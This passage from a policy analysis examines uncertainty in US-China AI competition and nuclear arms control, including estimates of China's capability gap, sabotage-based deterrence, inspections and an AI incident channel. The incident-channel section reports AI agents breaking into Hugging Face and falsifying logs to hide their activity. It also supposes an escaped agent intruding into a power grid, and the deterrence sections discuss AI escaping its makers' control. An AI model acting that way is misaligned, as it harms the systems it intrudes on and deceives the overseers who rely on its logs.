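None of these models lets one side attack or sabotage the other's programme. When a firm in a Fudenberg-Koh model discovers that its rival is racing, it can only start racing or keep going. A state might start a preventive war instead. That threat could make fast monitoring a stronger deterrent to cheating, but monitoring could also give a frightened government the evidence it needed to attack.

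The models also treat information as something the players either have or lack. Players cannot bluff, as Khrushchev did about his missiles, or fake an inspection. Disclosure does not help a rival copy the technology, although in real races it often would. The models also assume that the players know how dangerous the technology is, at least on average, when this may be the most important thing that neither side knows in a real race. Two governments with perfect information about each other could still race because both had underestimated the danger.

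Real governments can also be badly wrong about their rivals. The players in these models may be uncertain, but they use the correct odds. The models therefore have little direct bearing on cases like the missile gap, where accurate information about position might do more good than the models imply, because it would correct a mistake as well as reduce uncertainty.

Both Fudenberg-Koh papers model firms that maximise profits and care about a disaster only because it would end those profits. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Restraint would be easier for governments in one respect, because they should care about their citizens' lives as well as future income. But a government may fear that falling behind would end its country's independence, whereas a firm that falls behind loses customers. Rival great powers also have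 no shared government that could enforce an agreement between them, as firms in one country do.

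## How well do the United States and China know each other's AI?

The United States and China each know part of the other's position in AI, whereas the race models treat a rival's position as either known or unknown. Each country can test the other's released models, but it cannot easily find out what the other's developers are training now or what the rival government intends to do with it.

### What each side can see

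Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and American officials can examine them closely. The best American models are closed, and outsiders can only send requests to the company's servers. Chinese engineers learn a lot that way, but they see less than American testers do. In July 2026, for example, the British and American government testing bodies compared the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, with those of American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The American models ran without the safeguards that make their public versions refuse some requests, so a Chinese laboratory using the public versions could not have repeated the comparison.

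Outsiders also know more about how Chinese companies build their models than about how American companies build theirs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates how much computing went into training each model. It marks its figure for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as "Confident" and its figure for OpenAI's GPT-5 as "Speculative". It gives no figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Beijing may fill some of these gaps through spying.

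The United States and China can each read the other's published papers, photograph its large data centres from space and study what its listed companies report spending. But photographs don't show what a data centre is running, or whether engineers have found a way to train the same model with half the computing power. Military use is even harder to judge. Aaron Estes, a former American defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that a three-month lead in models could vanish if the other side were better at using AI to speed up military operations.

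Unreleased models are hidden, so a release can come as a shock. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American officials had until then taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of coding tests.

### How many months behind?

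The usual way to measure the gap is to find the American model that a new Chinese one matches and count the months between their releases. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), did it for DeepSeek's V4 Pro across five fields, including mathematics and software engineering. The UK AI Security Institute tested only hacking, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

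| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, on hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |

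The first two rows cover different periods, and the second compares open models with closed ones, whatever country they come from. China also has closed models, and American companies release some open ones. The two rows therefore don't show that China's lag has fallen from seven months to four.

How capable DeepSeek's V4 looks depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which chose its tests before seeing any results, found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 did well on published science and mathematics questions, scoring 90% on one set where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. But it scored only 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% on a programming test that CAISI had kept private, and 46% against 79% on a partly private test of abstract reasoning. DeepSeek may have picked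 tests on which V4 did well, or V4 may have learned from material similar to the public tests.

CAISI calculates overall scores by comparing models on the same questions and estimating both how hard each question is and how capable each model is. By those scores, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 had a 50% chance of solving.

Even with the same tests, estimates of how many months Chinese models lag behind US ones depend on the rule for matching models. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that two models rarely have exactly the same score, so an analyst must count from the next model above, the next one below, or a line fitted through them all. In Epoch AI's figures, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3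 Pro (153.5, released in November 2025). K2.6 was therefore eight months behind counting from GPT-5 and five months behind counting from Gemini 3 Pro.

The lag also differs between skills. AISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about four months behind on short hacking tasks but nearly seven on a simulated attack against a company network, which requires planning over many steps. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it is based on fewer simulations. K3 later beat GLM-5.2 on the same simulated attack, reaching step 17 of 32 on average, but the best American models reached 28.5. In another test, the best American models took full control of the target program in an average of 20 of 41 attempts, while K3 never did. K3 had supposedly erased the American lead in July, but these results put it far behind in the skill that worried security officials most.

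Claims that China has closed the AI gap with the United States often follow a Chinese release, when the gap is at its smallest. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up at the frontier, and the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that it was ninth by mid-September. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) suggested that the gap could grow to nine months because of export controls, China's still-maturing chip industry and an American crackdown on distillation, in which a company trains its model on a rival model's outputs.

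Caixin Global (2026) cites Stanford University's annual AI Index, which puts the difference in performance between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. That figure cannot be converted into months without knowing how fast scores are rising. Six to eight months seems the best estimate of the gap in general ability for 2026, though it covers only released models.

### A gap that depends on the leader

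China's AI capability depends partly on American progress, which the race models leave out by treating each side's capability as its own. Chinese companies can copy what works, train on the outputs of American AI models and use smuggled American chips. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States now and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help.

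The 13-to-14-month estimate may matter more to a government deciding whether it can safely slow down. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from and might slow down too. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that the useful question is how large the gap would then become. They separate what China can do with its own chips, researchers and data from what it gets from the United States. Nobody can observe that split directly, so the 13-to-14-month estimate is much less certain than the six-to-seven-month one. China's leaders may not know how large the gap would be either, since no Chinese company has had to compete without American models to learn from.

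### A quarter, an eighth or a sixteenth

Spending figures vary even more. The usual measure is capital spending by the largest technology companies, mostly on data centres and chips. By that measure, China will spend about one-eighth as much as the United States in 2026. A research team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, argues that this leaves out too much. The team estimates that all AI-related spending in China comes to about $220 billion, with $160 billion in capital spending and $60 billion for training and running models. That is roughly a quarter of the American total of about $840 billion, according to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest*.

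China appears further behind in computing power than in spending. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the American total at roughly 16 times China's. This may be compatible with China spending a quarter as much as the United States, because computing power builds up over several years and China cannot freely buy the best American chips. This year's spending is a better guide to what China is trying to do, while computing power is a better guide to what it can do now.

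An official can therefore call China a close competitor or a distant one without misstating any number. In the missile gap dispute, by contrast, American agencies disagreed about a single figure that satellites could eventually settle.

### Is Beijing in the same race?

American companies are openly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning a system that can match people at most mental work. The US government's AI plan is called "Winning the Race". Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China's policymakers want to make use of AI rather than achieve AGI (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). His earlier Brookings article, *China is running multiple AI races*, describes Chinese companies as competing to make AI cheaper, spread it through the economy and build it into physical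 machines.

A Foreign Policy article summarised by the news site Minval compares American thinking about the AI race with the missile gap. It argues that Washington is again measuring the wrong thing by focusing on the performance of the best models, while Beijing judges success by how widely people and firms use AI. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for 70% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030, although it is unclear what those percentages measure. Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in a year, more than the rest of the world combined.

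The comparison with Cold War estimates of Soviet missiles seems only half right. American analysts in 1957 had no Soviet missile to examine, but analysts today can download a Chinese model and test it, so they are less likely to be badly wrong about what China has already released. The comparison is better for how people infer intentions. Analysts in 1960 estimated the Soviet missile force partly from what they thought Soviet leaders must want. Americans who believe that AGI will determine the balance of power this century may likewise assume that Chinese leaders agree.

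But Chinese companies keep producing models close to the American frontier. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that the gap is "narrow and fragile". Chinese leaders have called for faster AI development, and the latest five-year plan orders "extraordinary measures" to make the country technologically self-reliant. China could therefore turn to AGI quickly if its leaders chose to. This doesn't prove that AGI is already Beijing's top priority, because a government that wanted only widespread use of AI would also want excellent models.

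In *Forged in a Knife Fight*, Lin (2026) thinks market forces drive Chinese AI as much as state direction does. Lin describes about 5,100 Chinese AI firms cutting prices and poaching each other's researchers, while provincial governments back competing local companies. If Lin is right, an American analyst who reads each new model as evidence of a national plan will overestimate how much Beijing planned.

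China's shortage of chips makes its aims harder to judge. As the earlier missile example showed, a rival's restraint is weak evidence of its intentions if an aggressive state would also have held back for lack of money. Brookings attributes China's approach both to constraints on the industry and to government policy. A government with no interest in AGI might put efficiency and wide use first, but so might one that wanted AGI and couldn't yet get enough computing power. American export controls may slow China down, but they also keep the United States from seeing what China would build with enough chips, which is one of the better tests of its intentions.

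Some claims about American and Chinese AI also come from groups with a stake in what people believe. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that technology companies promote the idea of a race with China to win military contracts and looser regulation, much as the US Air Force had an interest in predicting a large Soviet missile force. The Chinese Communist Party's main newspaper has called for more public confidence in the country's progress after online complaints that China was failing to use AI productively. Either side could still be right, but their interests are a reason to prefer tests and spending records to public statements.

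Even if China is racing for wide use, the competition isn't necessarily safer. In August 2026, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) delayed publishing its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks because of concern about the model's hacking abilities. Developers then downloaded it more than 1.4 million times, and no company or government can recall those copies. Within days of the release, one developer had published a version without the built-in safeguards.

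### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists hope that each side can deter the other from trying to dominate. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), its rivals sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks on a training run and, if those failed, bomb the data centre. A state that expects sabotage won't try to gain sole control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotage is easy enough that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

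The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which fear of nuclear retaliation deters a nuclear attack. A state that retaliates knows it has been attacked, but a saboteur has to act before the rival succeeds. The saboteur therefore has to judge which projects are bids for dominance, even though American and Chinese companies train large models all the time for commercial reasons.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this is much harder than the proposal assumes. Chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but a laboratory with a better method may need fewer of them. A breakthrough could also happen between observations. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that the proposal's threshold for action is too vague and may come too late, because states that wait until an AI is rapidly improving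 itself may have very little time left to act.

Stricter standards of evidence don't remove the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival has a 2% chance of making a real bid in any year. A government detects 80% of real bids, but in 5% of the other years it mistakes ordinary research for one. A warning would then be right only about 25% of the time. Demanding stronger evidence might cut the false warnings from 5% to 1% of those years, but raise the share of real bids the government misses from 20% to 60%. A warning would then be right about 45% of the time, so if the government attacked whenever it got one, more than half of its attacks would still hit a rival that had done nothing unusual.

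Both errors weaken deterrence. A rival has less reason to hold back if it expects its cheating to go unnoticed, or if it expects to be attacked even when it complies. The same problem arose in the earlier example of preventive war against a hidden weapons programme.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on espionage and greater openness to improve detection, which is reasonable because thousands of people work on the largest AI projects and many of them talk. Better detection would probably make ordinary commercial work less likely to provoke an attack. But it is unclear how a spy would recognise a bid for dominance when the company's own engineers might not know how powerful their next model will be. A Lowy Institute article also argues that there may be no decisive moment to detect. Unless superintelligence gave its owner an immediate and overwhelming advantage, Chinese laboratories would probably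 develop it soon after American laboratories did, as the Soviet Union soon built its own atomic bomb.

### The Manhattan trap

People who favour a government crash programme to build superintelligence usually argue that whoever gets it first will have a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the same belief is a reason not to race. If the advantage would be decisive, a rival that expects to lose the race has good reason to attack before the project succeeds. A system powerful enough to defeat a great power might also escape its makers' control. Even if it didn't, the few people in charge of it could overwhelm their own country's democratic institutions.

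They conclude that the two powers face a trust dilemma, like Rousseau's stag hunt, rather than the prisoner's dilemma that those racing often describe. Which description is right depends partly on how likely the winner is to lose control of its AI.

Suppose each state values dominating its rival at 10, being dominated at −10, mutual restraint at 0, and a loss of control at −100, whichever state loses control. If the winner has a 5% chance of losing control, racing while the other holds back is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5, so each state is tempted to race. At 15%, racing alone is worth −6.5, so each prefers restraint if it can count on the other to hold back too. The preference switches at about 9%.

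If its rival is racing, a state facing the 15% risk can expect −23.5 from holding back and −15 from racing with an even chance of winning, so it still races if it distrusts the rival. But if haste in a two-sided race raised the risk from 15% to 25%, racing would be worth −25, and the state would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

No government knows whether the true figure is 5% or 15%, and because this uncertainty is shared, spying on the rival won't resolve it. Each government also has to guess what the other believes. If both put the risk at 15%, but each thinks the other puts it at 5%, both will race even though neither wants to. Knowing what the rival fears would help in that case. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September 2026 of cyberattacks, data leaks and threats to the Communist Party's political control. As the Associated Press reported them,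 his warnings were about people misusing AI, and fear of misuse might not make Chinese leaders any more willing to stop a race.

The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* is weaker if AI gives only a modest advantage, but so is the case for a crash programme. People have the strongest grounds for rejecting the paper's conclusion if they expect a decisive advantage, think the chance of losing control is small, and expect a lagging rival to accept defeat without attacking.

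### Before anyone knows

The race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) may be most dangerous before anyone has built it or knows whether it is possible. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND argue that pursuing AGI could cause instability whether or not anyone achieves it. Governments' beliefs about whether AGI is feasible, and how much they would gain by getting it first, could matter as much as the technology itself.

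During this period, a state could attack because it wrongly believed its rival was about to succeed. It could also dismiss a real breakthrough as hype, since companies announce so many breakthroughs. Measurements of released models do only a little to prevent either mistake. They show that a Chinese model is about as good as an American one was seven months ago, but nobody knows what test score would correspond to a decisive military advantage.

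Researchers have used games to explore such situations. In *Intelligence Rising*, players take the roles of governments and technology companies and decide what to research and how to deal with their rivals as AI advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on facilitators' observations of 43 games over four years. Races tended to make the simulated world less stable, and avoiding catastrophe usually depended on international cooperation. Players often reached agreements, but these did not always hold. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

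These observations can help find problems that planners have overlooked, but they are weak evidence about how likely any outcome is. The game's designers decided how fast AI could advance and what it could do, so a game in which races end badly partly reflects their expectations. Players also know that their decisions have no real consequences. A real president might be more cautious, or might face pressure from generals and voters that no game reproduces. The facilitators reported patterns from their experience rather than results from a controlled experiment. To test whether ignorance itself makes players race, researchers could tell some groups how far their rivals had got, withhold that information from others, and compare their decisions.

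## What reduces the ignorance, and what does it cost?

Governments can learn about a rival by watching it, inspecting it, talking to it or reanalyzing what they already know. Satellite images let a government count a rival's missile silos, but they don't show why the rival has just launched a missile. The rival can explain the launch over the phone, though a call can't verify the number of silos. Some of the most informative methods would also give a rival information it could use to plan an attack.

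### Watching from a distance

Satellites are best at finding large things that stay in one place. In 2021 American researchers studying commercial satellite images found about 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen, in north-western China. The Chinese government had not announced them. The images could not show how many of the silos would hold missiles, or what China wanted them for.

Flying spy planes over a rival's territory can damage diplomacy. After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, Khrushchev walked out of a summit in Paris. The superpowers found satellites easier to accept. In their 1972 arms agreements, they promised not to interfere with each other's remote monitoring or deliberately hide weapons from it.

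Spies can find out about plans and doubts that cameras can't capture, but what they learn reassures only the government that employs them, as in Baliga and Sjöström's model. A government with a good source in a rival's defence ministry can't easily explain why it has stopped worrying, because doing so might get the source killed. Inspections avoid this problem because both governments know what the inspectors saw.

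### Counting warheads under New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, was the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear forces. As RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026) explains, it allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) warheads. Each country could deploy them on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and could have up to 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not deployed. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry, because neither side normally keeps its bombers loaded.

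Twice a year each government gave the other a list of its forces, base by base, with a serial number for every missile and bomber. Each also sent a notice when, for example, a missile moved to another base. Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year to check the lists, ten to bases with deployed weapons and eight to sites with only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the hosts said how many warheads were on each missile. The inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts opened its front section so the inspectors could count the warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads first, so the inspectors learned how many there were but not what they looked like.

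Checking one missile per visit could still expose large-scale cheating, because the hosts did not know which missile the inspectors would choose. Suppose a country secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles. Ten random checks a year would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of those missiles in the first year, and about an 88% chance over two years. The real odds were lower, because some visits went to bomber bases. If the country overloaded only 2% of its missiles, a year of checks would probably miss them all, but cheating on that scale would hardly change the balance of power.

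Both countries stopped the inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. Putin said that earlier arms treaties came from a climate of trust that no longer existed. The two countries soon stopped sending each other the data the treaty required, although Russia said it would keep to the treaty's limits.

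New START expired on 5 February 2026. Moscow had offered to keep observing its limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). The arms control podcasters Lewis and Stein (2026) mention reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. That period ended in August with no talks under way.

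The table shows what each side could learn about the other before and after.

| | While inspections were running | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Silos, submarines and bomber bases** | Satellites, lists and visits | Satellites |
| **Warheads on a particular missile** | A declared number, with spot checks | Estimates from spying and past data |
| **Missiles in storage or on the move** | Notices and serial numbers | Occasional sightings |
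| **Missile tests** | Advance notice, plus some flight data | Advance notice, under a separate agreement of 1988 |

The biggest loss is the warhead count. Suppose a country has 400 missiles, each carrying two warheads but able to carry five. Satellites can confirm the number of missiles but not how many warheads they carry, so to an outsider the total could be anything from 400 to 2,000. In *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double In Size* (2023), Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists estimated that the United States and Russia could each roughly double their deployed warheads using ones they already had in storage.

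Adding warheads to a whole missile force would take months or years, so the other side would have some chance of noticing. The old inspection data are also still useful, because neither side can change its whole force quickly. But the data get less useful every year, and a cautious planner may start to assume the worst.

### What the Shenzhen summit agreed

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin held their first three-way summit, in Shenzhen, China, and issued a four-point declaration. Xinhua published the full text as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), and the White House published its own version the same day as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Only the last point is about nuclear weapons. In it the leaders "reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear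 risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

Trump, Xi and Putin agreed to no limits, inspections or data exchange, and set no date for the dialogue. Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day his deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there was no basis for expecting negotiations soon. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* puts the American and Russian arsenals at more than 5,000 warheads each and China's at more than 600. China still says that the United States and Russia must make substantial cuts before it accepts any limits.

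The statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought is cheap talk. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on it in 1985, and the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France repeated it in the White House's *P5 statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races* (2022). Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and it then repeatedly made nuclear threats.

The promised dialogue could still produce agreements. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests starting with a three-way agreement to announce missile launches in advance. A more ambitious step would be a voluntary promise by all three to stay within New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China would probably be under that limit even if it loaded every launcher it has, so the promise would be easy for it to accept but a poor test of its intentions. The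 think tank warns that a limit without formal verification could become unstable.

### Notices and hotlines

A radar operator may be unable to tell a missile test from an attack, so the United States and Russia warn each other about launches through risk reduction centres that operate around the clock. On 11 September 2001, the United States used its centre to reassure the Kremlin that US defensive measures were not aimed at Russia. China has a launch notification agreement with Russia but not with the United States, although it chose to warn Washington before missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

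Advance notice of a rocket launch prevents a false alarm only if it reaches the people watching the radar. In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be a missile from an American submarine. President Yeltsin activated the briefcase he would have used to order a nuclear strike. After a few minutes, the crews could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

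Hotlines help rivals explain events that nobody planned. Washington and Moscow set theirs up in 1963 because messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban crisis. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, during the Arab-Israeli war in June 1967, American carrier aircraft took off to help it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow what the aircraft were doing. Such a message is also cheap talk, but Moscow had reason to believe it because neither side wanted a war over a misunderstanding and Soviet forces nearby could check where the aircraft went.

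China has been less reliable at keeping communication open. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that Beijing suspended its hotline with Washington in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but they have used it little. Military officials met in Washington on 2–3 November 2026 to work on crisis communication, and the American side gave no details of any agreement.

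Beijing may have a reason not to answer crisis hotlines. Chinese officials have compared them to seat belts that encourage a driver to speed, arguing that American ships and aircraft would take more risks near China if a phone call could smooth over any collision. If that is their reasoning, they think some uncertainty protects China, and better equipment won't help much. However, Xi proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for the three powers at Shenzhen, so this view may be changing.

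### Reading the evidence better

Better analysis is cheap and gives nothing away to the rival, and at Semipalatinsk it might have helped more than extra photographs. Appointing outsiders to challenge the official view is one way to get it, but the result depends heavily on who is chosen. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of hawkish experts known as Team B write a competing estimate of Soviet strategy. The panel found no evidence that the Soviet Union had a new way to detect American submarines without listening for them, and took that lack of evidence as a sign that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one.

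Checking forecasts against outcomes seems more promising. From 2011 an American intelligence research agency funded forecasting tournaments in which thousands of volunteers put probabilities on world events. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, with colleagues, found that brief training in probability and working in teams each made forecasts more accurate. Probabilities might also have prevented some of the confusion over the missile gap. The figure of 500 Soviet missiles would have been harder to mistake for a forecast if the agencies had said how likely they thought it was.

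But the tournaments mostly asked about events in the next year or so. Nobody can score forecasts of what a rival would do in its first nuclear crisis in the same way, because there are far too few cases. Forecasts also help only if leaders listen to their experts, and Yarhi-Milo found that they often don't.

### When an inspection helps an attacker

Rivals could often save a lot of money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, yet such agreements are uncommon. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute this to a conflict between transparency and security. Inspectors have to see enough to be confident that a state isn't cheating, but what they see may also help their own government attack that state. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection is both informative enough and safe enough.

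Suppose a treaty allows a country 60 missiles, which it hides among 300 shelters. It needs 20 left after an attack. Its rival has 120 warheads, each of which can destroy one shelter. If the rival doesn't know which shelters are occupied, an attack would destroy about 24 missiles and leave 36. If inspectors open every shelter, they can confirm that there are only 60 missiles, but the rival then knows where to aim and can destroy them all.

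If inspectors opened half of the 300 shelters, only about 12 missiles would survive an attack. For 20 to survive, the country can let inspectors open no more than 100. If it had ten more missiles than allowed, inspectors would find about 23 in those 100 shelters instead of the 20 they would expect, a difference that could easily be chance. A rival that insists on detecting a violation of that size needs more inspections than the country can accept, so there is no treaty.

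Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in great-power arms competition between the world wars, and in the Cold War. By their estimate, these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. In Iraq, some of the organisations that hid weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors searching for weapons would also learn how he was protected. According to reports in 1999, American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services. The superpowers had similar worries. In 1987 the United States dropped its demand to inspect almost any Soviet site at short notice, partly because the Soviet Union seemed willing to agree and would have wanted the same access to American sites.

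The theory explains why a state with nothing to hide might still refuse inspectors. It is harder to tell how often security concerns are the real obstacle, because a government that simply wants more weapons can also say that inspections would endanger its security.

New sensors could make the conflict worse. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that better satellites, drones and underwater sensors, and computers that can sort through what they collect, are making nuclear forces much harder to hide. To illustrate this, they modelled how radar satellites and drones could watch North Korea's roads for mobile missile launchers. They conclude that cutting arsenals is riskier than it used to be, since a smaller force is easier to find and destroy. Better sensors would reduce the need for inspectors, but a government might also be less willing to tell a rival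 how many missiles it has if that rival is close to being able to find them all.

Critics reply that the hiding side can adapt too, with decoys, jamming and more frequent moves. Russia and China are also far larger than North Korea and better able to shoot down drones. And an attacker has to find nearly everything at once. If it has a 95% chance of destroying each of 40 mobile missiles, independently of the others, it has only about a 13% chance of destroying them all. On average two would survive, enough to deter most leaders, though perhaps not a leader who was sure war was coming anyway.

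### Revealing only the agreed fact

Some forces can be counted without becoming easier to attack. A country can tell its rival how many missile submarines it has, and let inspectors count warheads while the boats are in port, without revealing where they go afterwards. In the shelter example, moving the missiles after each inspection would make the inspectors' knowledge of their locations useless. In 1979 the Carter administration planned a similar system, with 200 new missiles hidden among 4,600 shelters. Openings in the roofs would have let Soviet satellites check that the other shelters were empty, and crews would then have moved the missiles around. The plan was very expensive and unpopular in Utah and Nevada, where the shelters would have been built, and the Reagan administration dropped it.

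New START's warhead covers protected design secrets, but they would not be enough for a treaty that required countries to dismantle warheads, because inspectors would need to know that a covered object was a real warhead and not a dummy. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014). The hosts fire neutrons through the object at a bank of detectors. The pattern of neutrons that get through would normally reveal the design, so the hosts secretly load each detector with a starting count that cancels the pattern out. If 300 neutrons would pass through a real warhead to one detector, they start that detector at 700, and if 450 would reach another, they start it at 550. A dummy gives uneven totals, but a real warhead brings every detector to about 1,000, so the inspectors learn only that it is genuine.

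The hosts could try to cheat by choosing starting counts that suit a dummy. To prevent this, the hosts prepare several sets of detectors, and the inspectors decide at random which set to use on the object and which on a warhead they already trust, perhaps one they picked from a deployed missile. Researchers have since tested the idea on metal cubes, but no treaty uses it.

These methods help only governments that want their rivals to know something. France could use covers or neutron tests but has chosen to stop disclosing the size of its arsenal.

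### A phone line for AI accidents

The first formal talks between American and Chinese officials on AI risks, held in Geneva in 2024, went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. The two countries did agree that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in talks revived in 2026 after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company did not release it to the public at first.

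In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue. The first round had already taken place that month, during trade talks in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date of the next round as 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as upcoming.

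The channel was not ready either. On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were still setting it up, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). They also had to settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, what information it must share and what happens if it doesn't, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese account of the agenda. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would be at each end of the line.

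The channel could matter a lot if, for example, an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a Chinese power company's computers. Beijing would want to know whether an American company had lost control of the agent or the American government had sent it. Washington could call to say it was an accident, but it would say the same about a deliberate attack. To be convincing, it would need evidence, such as the company's records of the agent's instructions.

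Washington may not have that evidence. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says both governments would first need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Lee and Hedlin similarly argue that companies do not yet supply the information the channel needs. A company may sometimes not know what happened either. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

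Revealing such evidence is risky because records that prove an intrusion was accidental may also show how the agent got in, and the government receiving them could use the same method. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if the two sides can protect sensitive information. They might begin by sharing only basic facts, such as when the agent escaped and which addresses it used. These would help the other side stop the agent without explaining how to build one.

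After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Checking would be very hard because a weapon that waits for human approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other.

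### Checking what the chips are doing

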